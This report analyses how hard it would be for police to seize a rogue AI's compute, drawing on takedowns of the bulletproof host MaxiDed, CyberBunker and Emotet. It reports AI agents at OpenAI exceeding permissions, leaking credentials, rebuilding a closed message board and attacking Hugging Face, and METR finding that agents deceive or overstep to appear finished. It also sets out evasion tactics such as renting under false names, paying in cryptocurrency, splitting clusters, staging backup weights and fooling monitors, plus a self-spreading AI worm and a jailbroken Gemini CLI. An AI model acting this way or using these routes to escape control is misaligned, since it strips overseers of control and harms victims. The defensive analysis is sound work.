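An AI with money could rent its machines. The most detailed evidence on how well rented servers can be hidden comes from MaxiDed, the reseller that Dutch and Thai police closed in May 2018. Police arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator, and rebuilt its customer database from the seized servers. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed the records, which ran from January 2011 to the takedown. Two of the researchers worked for the Dutch police unit that provided the data, but the team checked it against archived web pages, payment records and a wiretap, and found few inconsistencies.

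MaxiDed was registered in Dominica and had no network or IP addresses of its own. It ran a marketplace on which 14 outside merchants offered servers from ordinary hosting companies, and it took 20% of each sale. Customers saw only the MaxiDed name. The merchants ticked boxes to show which kinds of abuse they allowed, such as sending spam or scanning the internet for weak machines. The staff left the worst uses off the public list, but a researcher who asked in a live chat for a server to control a botnet was offered one.

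The customers' servers were spread across 394 hosting companies. Fifteen of these held half of the abuse-tolerant servers that MaxiDed sold, so pressure on those fifteen would have hurt the business, but its merchants could have turned to hundreds of others. At its peak MaxiDed managed 1,620 active servers at once, more than the 1,250 in the METR calculation, though its servers were much cheaper.

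An outsider would have struggled to link these servers to MaxiDed. The best detection method at the time looked for blocks of addresses that a hosting company had publicly registered to a reseller. Noroozian and colleagues checked ten servers at each of 22 reputable companies. In 76% of cases the public records showed no reseller, and none of the records named MaxiDed. In 2016 the most successful list of abusive addresses the researchers could check flagged 85 of the 985 addresses they linked to MaxiDed's customers.

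The customers also planned for losing their servers. They paid in advance and got no refund if a hosting company cut them off, so those with the riskiest uses typically rented for 31 days at a time, compared with about 90 days for the safest uses. When a high-risk server was shut down early, the customer typically lost six days of rent. An AI could also rent by the month and treat each server as disposable.

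Police got past all this by targeting the marketplace. They wiretapped its main administrative server for more than two years, so the takedown took at least that long to prepare. MaxiDed advertised openly on the web, and its database recorded which addresses each of its 6,782 paying customers had used. If an AI rented from such a host, a similar database would record its addresses, and police who seized the database could ask each hosting company for the machines. If the AI instead rented directly from several hundred companies, under a different name at each, no single seizure would reveal all its machines.

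The seizure probably did not disrupt MaxiDed's merchants, who could offer the same servers through another marketplace. But MaxiDed's own business was fragile. Noroozian and colleagues put its profit at about $280,000 over seven years, before wages and office costs, and it was losing money by 2017. They suggest that even a small rise in costs, for example from precautions against prosecution, might close such a business. A customer that needed 64 data-centre chips could make such a business less fragile, because it would spend more in a few years than MaxiDed took in from all its customers.

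### What could give the machines away

Chip purchases, payments, power use and internet traffic could all lead investigators to a rogue AI. Published accounts of takedowns show police using payments and traffic, but not chip purchases or power use.

Money is a stronger lead for finding a rogue AI than for investigating most cybercrime. At an assumed rental price of $2 per hour for an H100 (rates vary), one copy of the 5 TB model on 64 chips would cost about $1.1 million a year, and METR's 10,000 chips would cost about $175 million a year. Emotet's operators spent less than $250,000 a year on infrastructure, so an AI that paid for even 64 chips would have to earn and move more than four times as much.

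Police have used payment records mainly to confirm what they already suspected. In the MaxiDed case, Dutch police obtained ten days of records for one of its accounts at the online payment service WebMoney, and 17 of the 31 payments in MaxiDed's own books matched those records. The CyberBunker judges traced Xennt's rental income through his bank account after the arrests. Payment companies can act without police, and PayPal became much harder for MaxiDed to use in 2015. But MaxiDed already took Bitcoin by then, and it added eight more cryptocurrencies in late 2017. Noroozian and colleagues think that cutting off WebMoney would have worked in the early years, but that cryptocurrency later made this much harder. An AI could pay in cryptocurrency from the start, though it would still have to find companies willing to rent data-centre chips that way.

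Nobody appears to have found a botnet or bulletproof host through its hardware purchases, because criminals can use any ordinary server. Checks on chip sales would be a new tool, which might catch an AI that bought 64 data-centre chips but probably not one that needed a single gaming card. An AI that rented machines would also leave a trace, because it would have to open an account. In spring 2026 one LessWrong commenter reported that almost none of the agents they had used could pass a common test for telling people from bots. The commenter expected replicating agents to fail many times before they succeeded, which would give people a chance to notice. Newer models may do better, and a human helper could pass the test for them.

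Power use would expose only a large cluster in one place. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts under full load, so eight servers draw about 80. Many office buildings already use that much, so the LessWrong user who thought small clusters could go unnoticed in them is probably right. All 1,250 servers would draw about 12.5 megawatts, which nobody gets without arranging it with an electricity company. But an AI could spread them over about 156 buildings, each drawing only about 80 kilowatts. A gaming computer running a small model would use no more power than one running a game.

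Network traffic has been the most useful clue for tracking criminals. It led Dutch police from one Emotet server to the next, and sinkholes depend on it. Complaints from victims also help. When Dutch police seized five servers in an Amsterdam data centre in 2019, people had already complained thousands of times about malware from them, according to The Register's *Huygens if true* (2019).

All of these leads come from what the machines do to other people's computers. An AI that did ordinary paid work would send very little traffic to the outside. Writing 15,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes each, would take about half a megabit per second, roughly a hundredth of the CyberBunker traffic that Kopp and colleagues sampled. The much larger flow between the AI's own servers would stay inside the data centre. Copying the 5 TB of weights to a new site would be more noticeable, since that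 is more than a quarter of all the traffic in their six-week sample, but companies send files of that size for ordinary reasons.

A network operator can miss even attacks carried over its own network, or at least claim to have missed them. Krebs on Security reported that the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant had reviewed data showing that WorkTitans and MIRhosting were the networks most used in pro-Russian attacks on Danish government bodies in the week of Denmark's municipal elections in November 2025. MIRhosting replied that it had seen no unusual traffic that week and had received no complaints or official requests before the newspaper's report.

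### An AI that steals its machines

An AI that broke into other people's computers wouldn't need to buy or rent chips. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes an experimental worm, which is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so owners could stop them by fixing the weaknesses those attacks relied on. This one used an open-weight language model to choose an attack for each machine it reached.

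The model was small enough to run on one graphics chip. When the worm took over a computer with a suitable chip, it installed a copy of the model. Machines without such a chip, such as printers and other small devices, sent their queries to a machine that had one.

The researchers tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines running Linux, Windows or the software of small connected devices, each with a weakness of a kind common in company networks. In 15 seven-day runs without human help, the worm on average found 31.3 weaknesses, gained high-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The preprint states that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses found. The worm also broke in through three weaknesses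 that became public only after the model's training ended, because it could read the published warnings.

The result shows that a small model can keep itself running on stolen hardware, at least on a network prepared for the test. The study leaves open how quickly such a worm would spread through a company that fixes known weaknesses and monitors its network. It is a preprint, and the researchers withheld many technical details for safety. They also did not try to make the worm hide, so its traces are little guide to how easily police could find one designed to hide.

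Guan and colleagues point out that no AI company could stop this worm by closing an account, because it uses no company's model. They also argue that the network has no single point of control that could be removed to halt the spread. That makes it harder to take over than Emotet, which depended on three main servers. But most of the small devices can't do anything without a machine that runs the model. If police or the owners cleaned the machines with graphics chips, those devices would be stuck until they could reach another copy of the model. Investigators would therefore do better to look for machines with graphics chips before small devices such as printers.

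A worm like this commits a crime on every machine it enters, so police would have victims, logs and a legal reason to act.

### MoltBunker and agents without weights

An agent can also copy itself without copying the model it uses. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay posted on LessWrong in early 2026, considers agents built with OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out long tasks on a computer. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one such agent from another. Copying them takes less than a second, whereas the weights of a large model are something like a million times larger. The new copy then sends its requests to a model that some company runs.

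The essay was prompted by MoltBunker, a project that claimed to let agents rent computing power and copy themselves across a network of machines with no central gatekeeper. It advertised itself as a "permissionless, high-availability, unstoppable bunker for AI Bots", according to the cloud-services company Mission Cloud. Mission Cloud's blog also repeated the claims that users pay in cryptocurrency, that the system keeps no logs and has no off switch, and that agents built it without their human owners.

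There is little reason to believe most of this. The essay calls MoltBunker a probable cryptocurrency scam that will never work. Another LessWrong user looked into it and found a code page that had attracted almost no interest, no working demonstration, and a supposed parent company whose website was a single blank page. The claim that agents built it is also doubtful, because it depends on Moltbook, a social network said to have 1.5 million AI agents. Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune that the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled those agents, an average of 88 each.

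A working version may still appear, and the essay estimated that this could plausibly happen within a year. It would be a bulletproof host with no operator to arrest. Police would have to find the individual machines, but each would have an owner who had chosen to rent it out and could be ordered to stop.

Such an agent would still depend on the company that runs its model, which could cut the agent off as soon as it recognised the requests, wherever the agent's files were. Of the criminal services described so far, perhaps only CyberBunker depended as heavily on a single supplier, its upstream provider. The agent could switch to another company, though, or disguise its requests by splitting a suspicious task into harmless-looking pieces. It could also use an open-weight model on rented or stolen chips. No model company could then cut it off, and police would again have to find and reach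 the hardware. *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that in early 2026 only the most advanced models could run such agents for long, and predicts that open models will catch up.

The essay also recommends that hosting companies watch for servers that contact AI companies unusually often. Many ordinary websites do this too, so a host would need another reason to suspect a particular server.

### An AI that breaks no law

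Several people in the LessWrong discussions worried that police would have no grounds to act against an AI that pays its bills and commits no crime. The police record partly supports them, since every takedown described here began with a suspected crime or a breach of sanctions, and none targeted a customer who had done nothing illegal. A law-abiding AI would also be hard to notice. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that to a hosting company it would look like any other web application that uses a language model. It also would not attract thousands of complaints, as the Amsterdam servers did.

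But the grounds for takedowns have been broader than hacking. *MaxiDed take down*, a Dutch National Police notice, based the case on the fact that MaxiDed rented out servers that criminals could use for spam and denial-of-service attacks. Police did not need to show that MaxiDed itself had attacked anyone. The CyberBunker convictions also did not depend on proof that the operators had aided particular crimes.

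The charge in the Dutch sanctions case against the two men behind WorkTitans and MIRhosting covers making economic resources available to sanctioned parties, even indirectly, according to Krebs on Security. Governments had made a business relationship a possible crime by adding names to a sanctions list, without passing a new law. They could in principle sanction a company that an AI used as a front, and any host that kept serving it would then be breaking the law.

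Sanctions would be poorly suited to this. They apply to people and organisations, and it's unclear whether a government could sanction an AI that had no legal identity or owner. Sanctioning a front company would work only until the AI moved to another, as Stark's owners did.

A rogue AI also probably could not stay entirely within the law. Its developer might have a claim to escaped weights, and an AI that opened an account under a false name would have lied to the company and perhaps to a bank, which is a crime in many countries. To stay legal, the AI would need openly published weights, an honest account and a legal income. Somebody would probably have to open that account for it, and police could at least find and question that person.

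A rogue AI might do no harm for a long time, and a court would be right to ask why police wanted to switch it off. Legislators could give police grounds to act in advance, for example by requiring every AI system that rents computing power to have a person who is responsible for it and able to stop it. Running one without such a person would then be an offence, and police could seize the machines without waiting for a victim. Records from the bulletproof host MaxiDed suggest that hosts would not always know which customers the rule covered.

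## Would an AI recover faster than criminals do?

Police kept the Emotet botnet offline for 292 days, while half of the booters that returned after the December 2022 seizures were back within 19 hours. An AI that recovered as fast as those booters would be online almost all the time, because police usually need months to prepare each operation.

Criminal services come back after takedowns because their operators are still free, spare servers or backups survive, customers still want the service, or the weaknesses that let the malware in remain. Some of these causes would be stronger for an AI and others weaker.

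### Operators who stay free

An arrest removes someone who knows how to run a criminal service. It can also frighten others into quitting, as the December seizures seem to have done to some booter operators.

An AI's skills are in its weights, so every running copy could do an operator's work, such as renting servers, repairing the network and looking for new machines. Police could arrest a human helper, but the nearest thing to arresting the AI would be to delete every copy of it. It is also unclear what would deter an AI. The National Crime Agency's adverts and fake booters deterred people who did not want trouble with the police. An AI with a goal might avoid actions that risked its deletion, or it might just hide better.

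If police seized a machine with the AI's weights on it, they could run that copy on isolated computers, put it in the position of the copies still at large, and watch what it did. This might give them a way to predict the other copies' actions that an arrest never provides. Copies with the same weights would probably make similar choices, at least until their notes and plans diverged. This method is untested, and it would work badly if the AI recognised the set-up.

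METR found that roughly 700 AI agents took part in the six-day attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and that about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board, where agents in other tests could pick them up, according to OpenAI's technical report. Stopping that one agent afterwards would have achieved nothing. But all the agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could in principle switch off all 700 together, whereas police can't stop 700 criminals at once.

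OpenAI had already closed an earlier message board, and the agents replaced it much as criminals bring back a service after a takedown. The agents had built that board on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. On 5 July OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had set up a new board by a different method. The agents were therefore without a board for about three days, but took only about one day to replace it once they were running again.

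While the first board was in use, OpenAI trained the agents that later found the new method. Its staff removed the server, but the model may already have learned to look for such a channel, much as Qakbot's operators kept their skills when they lost their botnet. The comparison is limited because OpenAI restarted the agents itself, before the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents understood how much the agents were communicating.

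An operator also has to outwit the people looking for him. Emotet's operators learned to recognise researchers' decoys, and the owners of Stark Industries moved their assets before the EU imposed sanctions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes AI agents as significantly weaker at tasks that require strategic judgment, stealth or predicting what an opponent will do. The report covers models that companies were using internally in early 2026, and later models may be better at these tasks. If they are not, an AI might rebuild its servers quickly and then lose them again through a mistake that an experienced criminal would avoid.

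### A new control server in six minutes

In March 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal had an AI move his botnet to a new command-and-control server. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, published by the security company Trend Micro, reconstructs the move from more than 200 logs of his sessions with Gemini CLI, a Google program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a computer. The botnet consisted of eight computers in a dental clinic.

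The man had asked the AI to write up how the old system worked. At 12:42 UTC on 23 March he told it to study the migration, and by 12:48 it had fixed several errors and started a new server on a rented machine. But none of the clinic's computers connected to the new server, as the man learned when he came back from a break at 14:20. At 15:12 the AI worked out that the old server was still running and receiving part of the traffic. The man shut the old server down at 15:22, and all the infected computers reconnected.

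Setting up a server took six minutes, but the botnet was working again only after two hours and forty minutes. The longer time is the one to compare with downtime. It is not especially fast, since booter operators in May 2023 typically needed about two hours to get a working site after registering a new domain.

More than half of the 160 minutes passed between the server's start and the man's return from his break. An AI that did not have to wait for him might have finished in about 68 minutes, or sooner if it had checked the connections straight away. It would also have needed to be able to shut down the old server, which the man did in this case.

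Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* describes a move that did not follow a seizure. The man changed his system because firewalls and antivirus software had begun to block the clinic's connections to it, so the case doesn't measure recovery from a takedown. If police had seized his old server, he would have avoided the fault in which it kept taking traffic from the new one. But the clinic's computers could reach both servers only because he still controlled the address they used. If police had seized the domain name too, his new server might have had no computers to control.

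TrendAI concludes that takedowns will have less effect when attackers can rebuild from three text files totaling about 5 kilobytes. The company sells protection against such attackers, but its point is reasonable for servers, which criminals could already replace quickly. It applies less to infected computers. After the mass uninstall, Emotet's operators had to find new ones, which text files could not have supplied. TrendAI recommends that defenders who remove a server also use network blocking and watch for attempts to reconnect.

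The man chose the targets and goals throughout. TrendAI estimates that the AI did all the coding and about 90% of the debugging. The case is therefore better evidence of how little skill a human operator now needs than of what an AI would do alone. Gemini also refused some requests, including one for a self-spreading program, and the man gave up when he could not get around a refusal.

### Backups and the chips to run them

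Police seized backups of Emotet, but criminals still rebuilt the botnet. One copy of an AI's weights would be enough to restore all the skills it gained in training. If the developer has published the weights, police cannot remove every copy.

How quickly an AI could move a copy depends on the model's size and the connection speed. The table uses the model sizes from the earlier hardware estimates and assumes a data-centre connection of 1 gigabyte per second and a home upload speed of 10 megabits per second.

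| Weights | Copying time from a data centre | Copying time from a home |
|---|---|---|
| 5 TB (guess for a leading model) | about 83 minutes | about 46 days |
| 500 GB (Kimi K2) | about 8 minutes | about 5 days |
| 13 GB (a model for one gaming card) | 13 seconds | about 3 hours |

A large model on a fast connection could thus copy itself out of a data centre in less time than the dental clinic's computers took to reconnect. It would have to finish before the police arrived or already have a copy elsewhere, because a surprise raid would stop any copying in progress.

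A copy of the AI's weights on a disk would do nothing until a helper or another program loaded it onto suitable chips, and the 5 TB model would need about 64 of them. Criminals are in the opposite position, because they can rent another web server in minutes but cannot easily replace a skilled operator. If police seized chips that an AI had bought, it would have to pay for new ones and find a seller who did not ask questions. If it had rented them, it would lose only the rent it had paid in advance, but it would still have to find another company with 64 chips available.

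An AI could prepare for a takedown by renting a second set of chips and leaving them idle. That would double its rent of about $1.1 million a year under the earlier assumptions and create another account for investigators to find. It could also switch to a smaller model, which would be cheap and quick but would leave it less capable until it found better hardware.

The weights also lack whatever the AI learned after training. A restored copy would not know the passwords, account details or locations of its other machines unless the AI had saved them separately. Without that information, it would be like Emotet's operators, who still had their code but had to find new victims.

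If a large AI needed a week to find new chips, and police needed 150 days after each return to shut it down again, the AI would be offline about 4% of the time. Police needed roughly 150 days for the second operation against StealC. If they could find the AI within a week of each return, it would be offline half the time. Police would gain far more by preparing faster than by making each seizure slightly more thorough, unless they could seize every copy.

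### Customers

Most visitors to the seized booters did not follow them to their new addresses. Police cannot count on an AI losing customers in the same way, because it may not have any. An AI that stole its computing power could keep running without income. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no income either, and ran on machines that OpenAI was paying for.

An AI that rented its machines would need money, which it might earn by selling services. A seizure could cut it off from its payment accounts and clients, forcing it to find new ones under another name. It might recover more easily than the booter operators did, since clients who paid a front company for translations or software would not necessarily know who had done the work. Clients who had not heard about the seizure would have no reason to leave. If the AI had saved enough cryptocurrency, it could put off finding new clients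 for months.

An AI without customers could also return with less chance of being noticed. Vu and colleagues could time the booters' returns because the operators announced their new addresses on Telegram. An AI with no one to inform would make no such announcement, so police might think it was gone when it had been running for weeks. Downtime as defined here ends with the observed return, so it could greatly overstate how long such an AI had been down.

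### Weaknesses that stay open

Emotet returned through TrickBot, which police had left on some of the same computers, and the KV-botnet appears to have used outdated routers again. An AI could exploit old weaknesses too. It might also find new ones, and then fixing the old ones would give defenders less time than it does against criminals.

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw to take over a package server. OpenAI closed the flaw on 5 and 6 July and reported it to the server's maker. By 9 July, only four days after the server went offline, an agent had found another flaw that gave it access to the internet. Emotet's operators, by contrast, never fully recovered from Microsoft's decision to block macros.

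The agents might be slower elsewhere, because OpenAI was testing them on hacking with some safeguards switched off and supplied all the computing power. Even so, Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions they took in the attack on Hugging Face failed. A target that fixes its systems and watches them closely should give an AI fewer chances, but an AI can make far more failed attempts than a human intruder can.

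Clean-up also has to include the credentials an AI has collected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. On 19 July another model in a separate testing run found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create new administrator access. An investigator who removed the first group of agents but not those keys would have left a way back in, as police did when they removed Emotet but not TrickBot.

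### METR's test of how firmly agents could hold on

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, gives the best outside assessment of how well AI agents could resist being shut down. It covers agents inside four AI companies, where the company owns the machines and needs no warrant to shut them down. METR found that these agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it withstand a high-priority company effort to shut it down. It also found that they could not hide a rogue deployment of significant size from an active investigation.

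METR assessed what agents could do using information from the companies, six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. Agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, mainly where progress was easy to check.

METR also found that when tasks were difficult, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. Criminals rebuild a botnet to keep it, but an agent that breaks rules to finish a test may have no reason to continue once the test is over.

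A METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of an AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR judged that it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because advanced models rely on written reasoning for hard tasks. This judgment would be weaker if models learned to plan without writing their reasoning down.

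In July, after METR's report, agents at OpenAI gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI began to contain them the day after it noticed suspicious activity, which is consistent with METR's finding that a determined company could shut such agents down. The incident is weak support for that finding because the agents were trying to pass a hacking test, and there is no sign they were trying to survive. The finding also applies only to the models METR assessed, and METR expected newer ones to do better within months.

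### How long AI incidents went unnoticed

A fast response helps little if nobody has noticed the problem. OpenAI had several signs that its agents were misbehaving before it connected them with the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server; at about this time an internal team sees some of the forbidden activity |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test but let the test run on |
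| 5 July | OpenAI takes the package server offline |
| 8 July | Agents have a new message board and internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and begins to contain them |

The dates come from OpenAI, except the date of the announcement, which Hugging Face published. Fortune dates the attack from 9 to 13 July, based on Hugging Face's evidence. The dates probably differ because OpenAI's cover only the successful compromise, not the agents' earlier preparations.

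OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible on 20 July, seven days after the attack ended and 23 days after the alert of 27 June. It found out almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that had turned up in its internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Four days earlier, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI.

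Hugging Face noticed the intrusion faster, within a few days at most, since its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates the detection to the week of 13 July. The company removed the intruders from its systems and reported the break-in to the police, but it did not know which AI model had attacked it or who was running the model. Participants in RAND's simulated response to rogue AI agents had the same difficulty, and Smith and colleagues list attribution as a key need for shaping an international response.

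Another incident took much longer to reach the authorities. On 18 June 2026 an AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, and the government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. The 84 days are an upper limit on how long the access went unnoticed, because people may have known about it before they reported it.

These periods are much shorter than police lead times, which ran from a few months for repeat operations to five years for CyberBunker and nine for Sality. The two are not directly comparable, because lead time starts when somebody begins to investigate. OpenAI's lead time was about one day, from 19 to 20 July. The company owned the machines, could stop them without asking a judge, and did not have to prove who had committed a crime.

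Police facing rogue compute on other people's machines would be closer to Hugging Face's position. They would know that something had attacked a victim and would have to trace it to machines that might be in several countries. The days or weeks before anyone noticed would add to their lead time. An AI could do a lot in that time. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, a worm copied itself through up to seven generations within a week, though on a network prepared for the test.

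AI could also speed up some of the investigators' work. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and estimates that they did in hours what would normally take days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. The same model completed the full cycle of break-in and copying in Anthropic's experiment.

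Faster analysis would have shortened some police operations more than others. Dutch police spent about nine months mapping Emotet's network, and AI might have cut that considerably. But AI would not have eliminated the five months when they could not enter servers in Russia, and German prosecutors would still have had to prove what CyberBunker's staff knew. A rogue AI might force governments to act before finishing such work. They would then have to accept more mistakes and decide in advance who could give the order.

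### Extreme options if seizure cannot keep up

If an AI had spread around the world faster than authorities could seize its machines, governments might consider measures that also harmed everyone else. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three such measures for RAND, choosing ones that might work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He assumed an AI that posed an imminent and catastrophic threat, which is a far worse case than a few hidden copies.

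The first measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, where the electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics and power grids without destroying buildings. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, and they could not all happen at once. Ordinary building materials would weaken the pulse, perhaps especially at large data centres, and nobody can test how much equipment would fail. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and strike back. Damage to power supplies could also hurt people's ability to fight the AI more than it hurt the AI.

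Vermeer's second measure is to shut down the internet, and he considers three methods. Governments could make the largest networks withdraw the routes that tell others how to reach them, but most of these networks are probably outside the United States. They could disable the root servers of the internet's directory of names. Nine of the twelve organisations that run these servers have headquarters in the United States, so it would have a better chance with this method. But copies of the directory elsewhere would keep many names working for about a day, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead. Governments could also disconnect the exchange points where networks meet. He considers complete disconnection infeasible because there are more than a thousand exchanges and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Losing the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and key groups of cables would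 still disrupt most traffic.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating. Officials would still have to organise its removal from each machine without the internet. Segerie objected to a shutdown because the world's logistics depend on the internet, and Vermeer expects one to seriously harm finance, public safety and other essential services.

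His third measure is to release other AI software against the rogue AI. One type would copy itself widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. Another would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer thinks such tools might work better than the other two measures, but they do not exist yet. To beat a capable AI, they might need so much independence that people could lose control of them as well.

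Defenders would have one advantage, because they could use whole data centres while a rogue AI might have to find computing power on scattered machines. This limit would also slow a large AI's recovery after a seizure, but it would matter less if the AI could do serious harm with a model small enough to run on a gaming card.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and he puts the most emphasis on preventing that spread. His comparison leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, but he notes that they would probably be better wherever authorities could identify the targets. Governments that had agreed on plans before a crisis could also coordinate local, regional and national action, without having to choose between doing nothing and one country imposing a worldwide measure.
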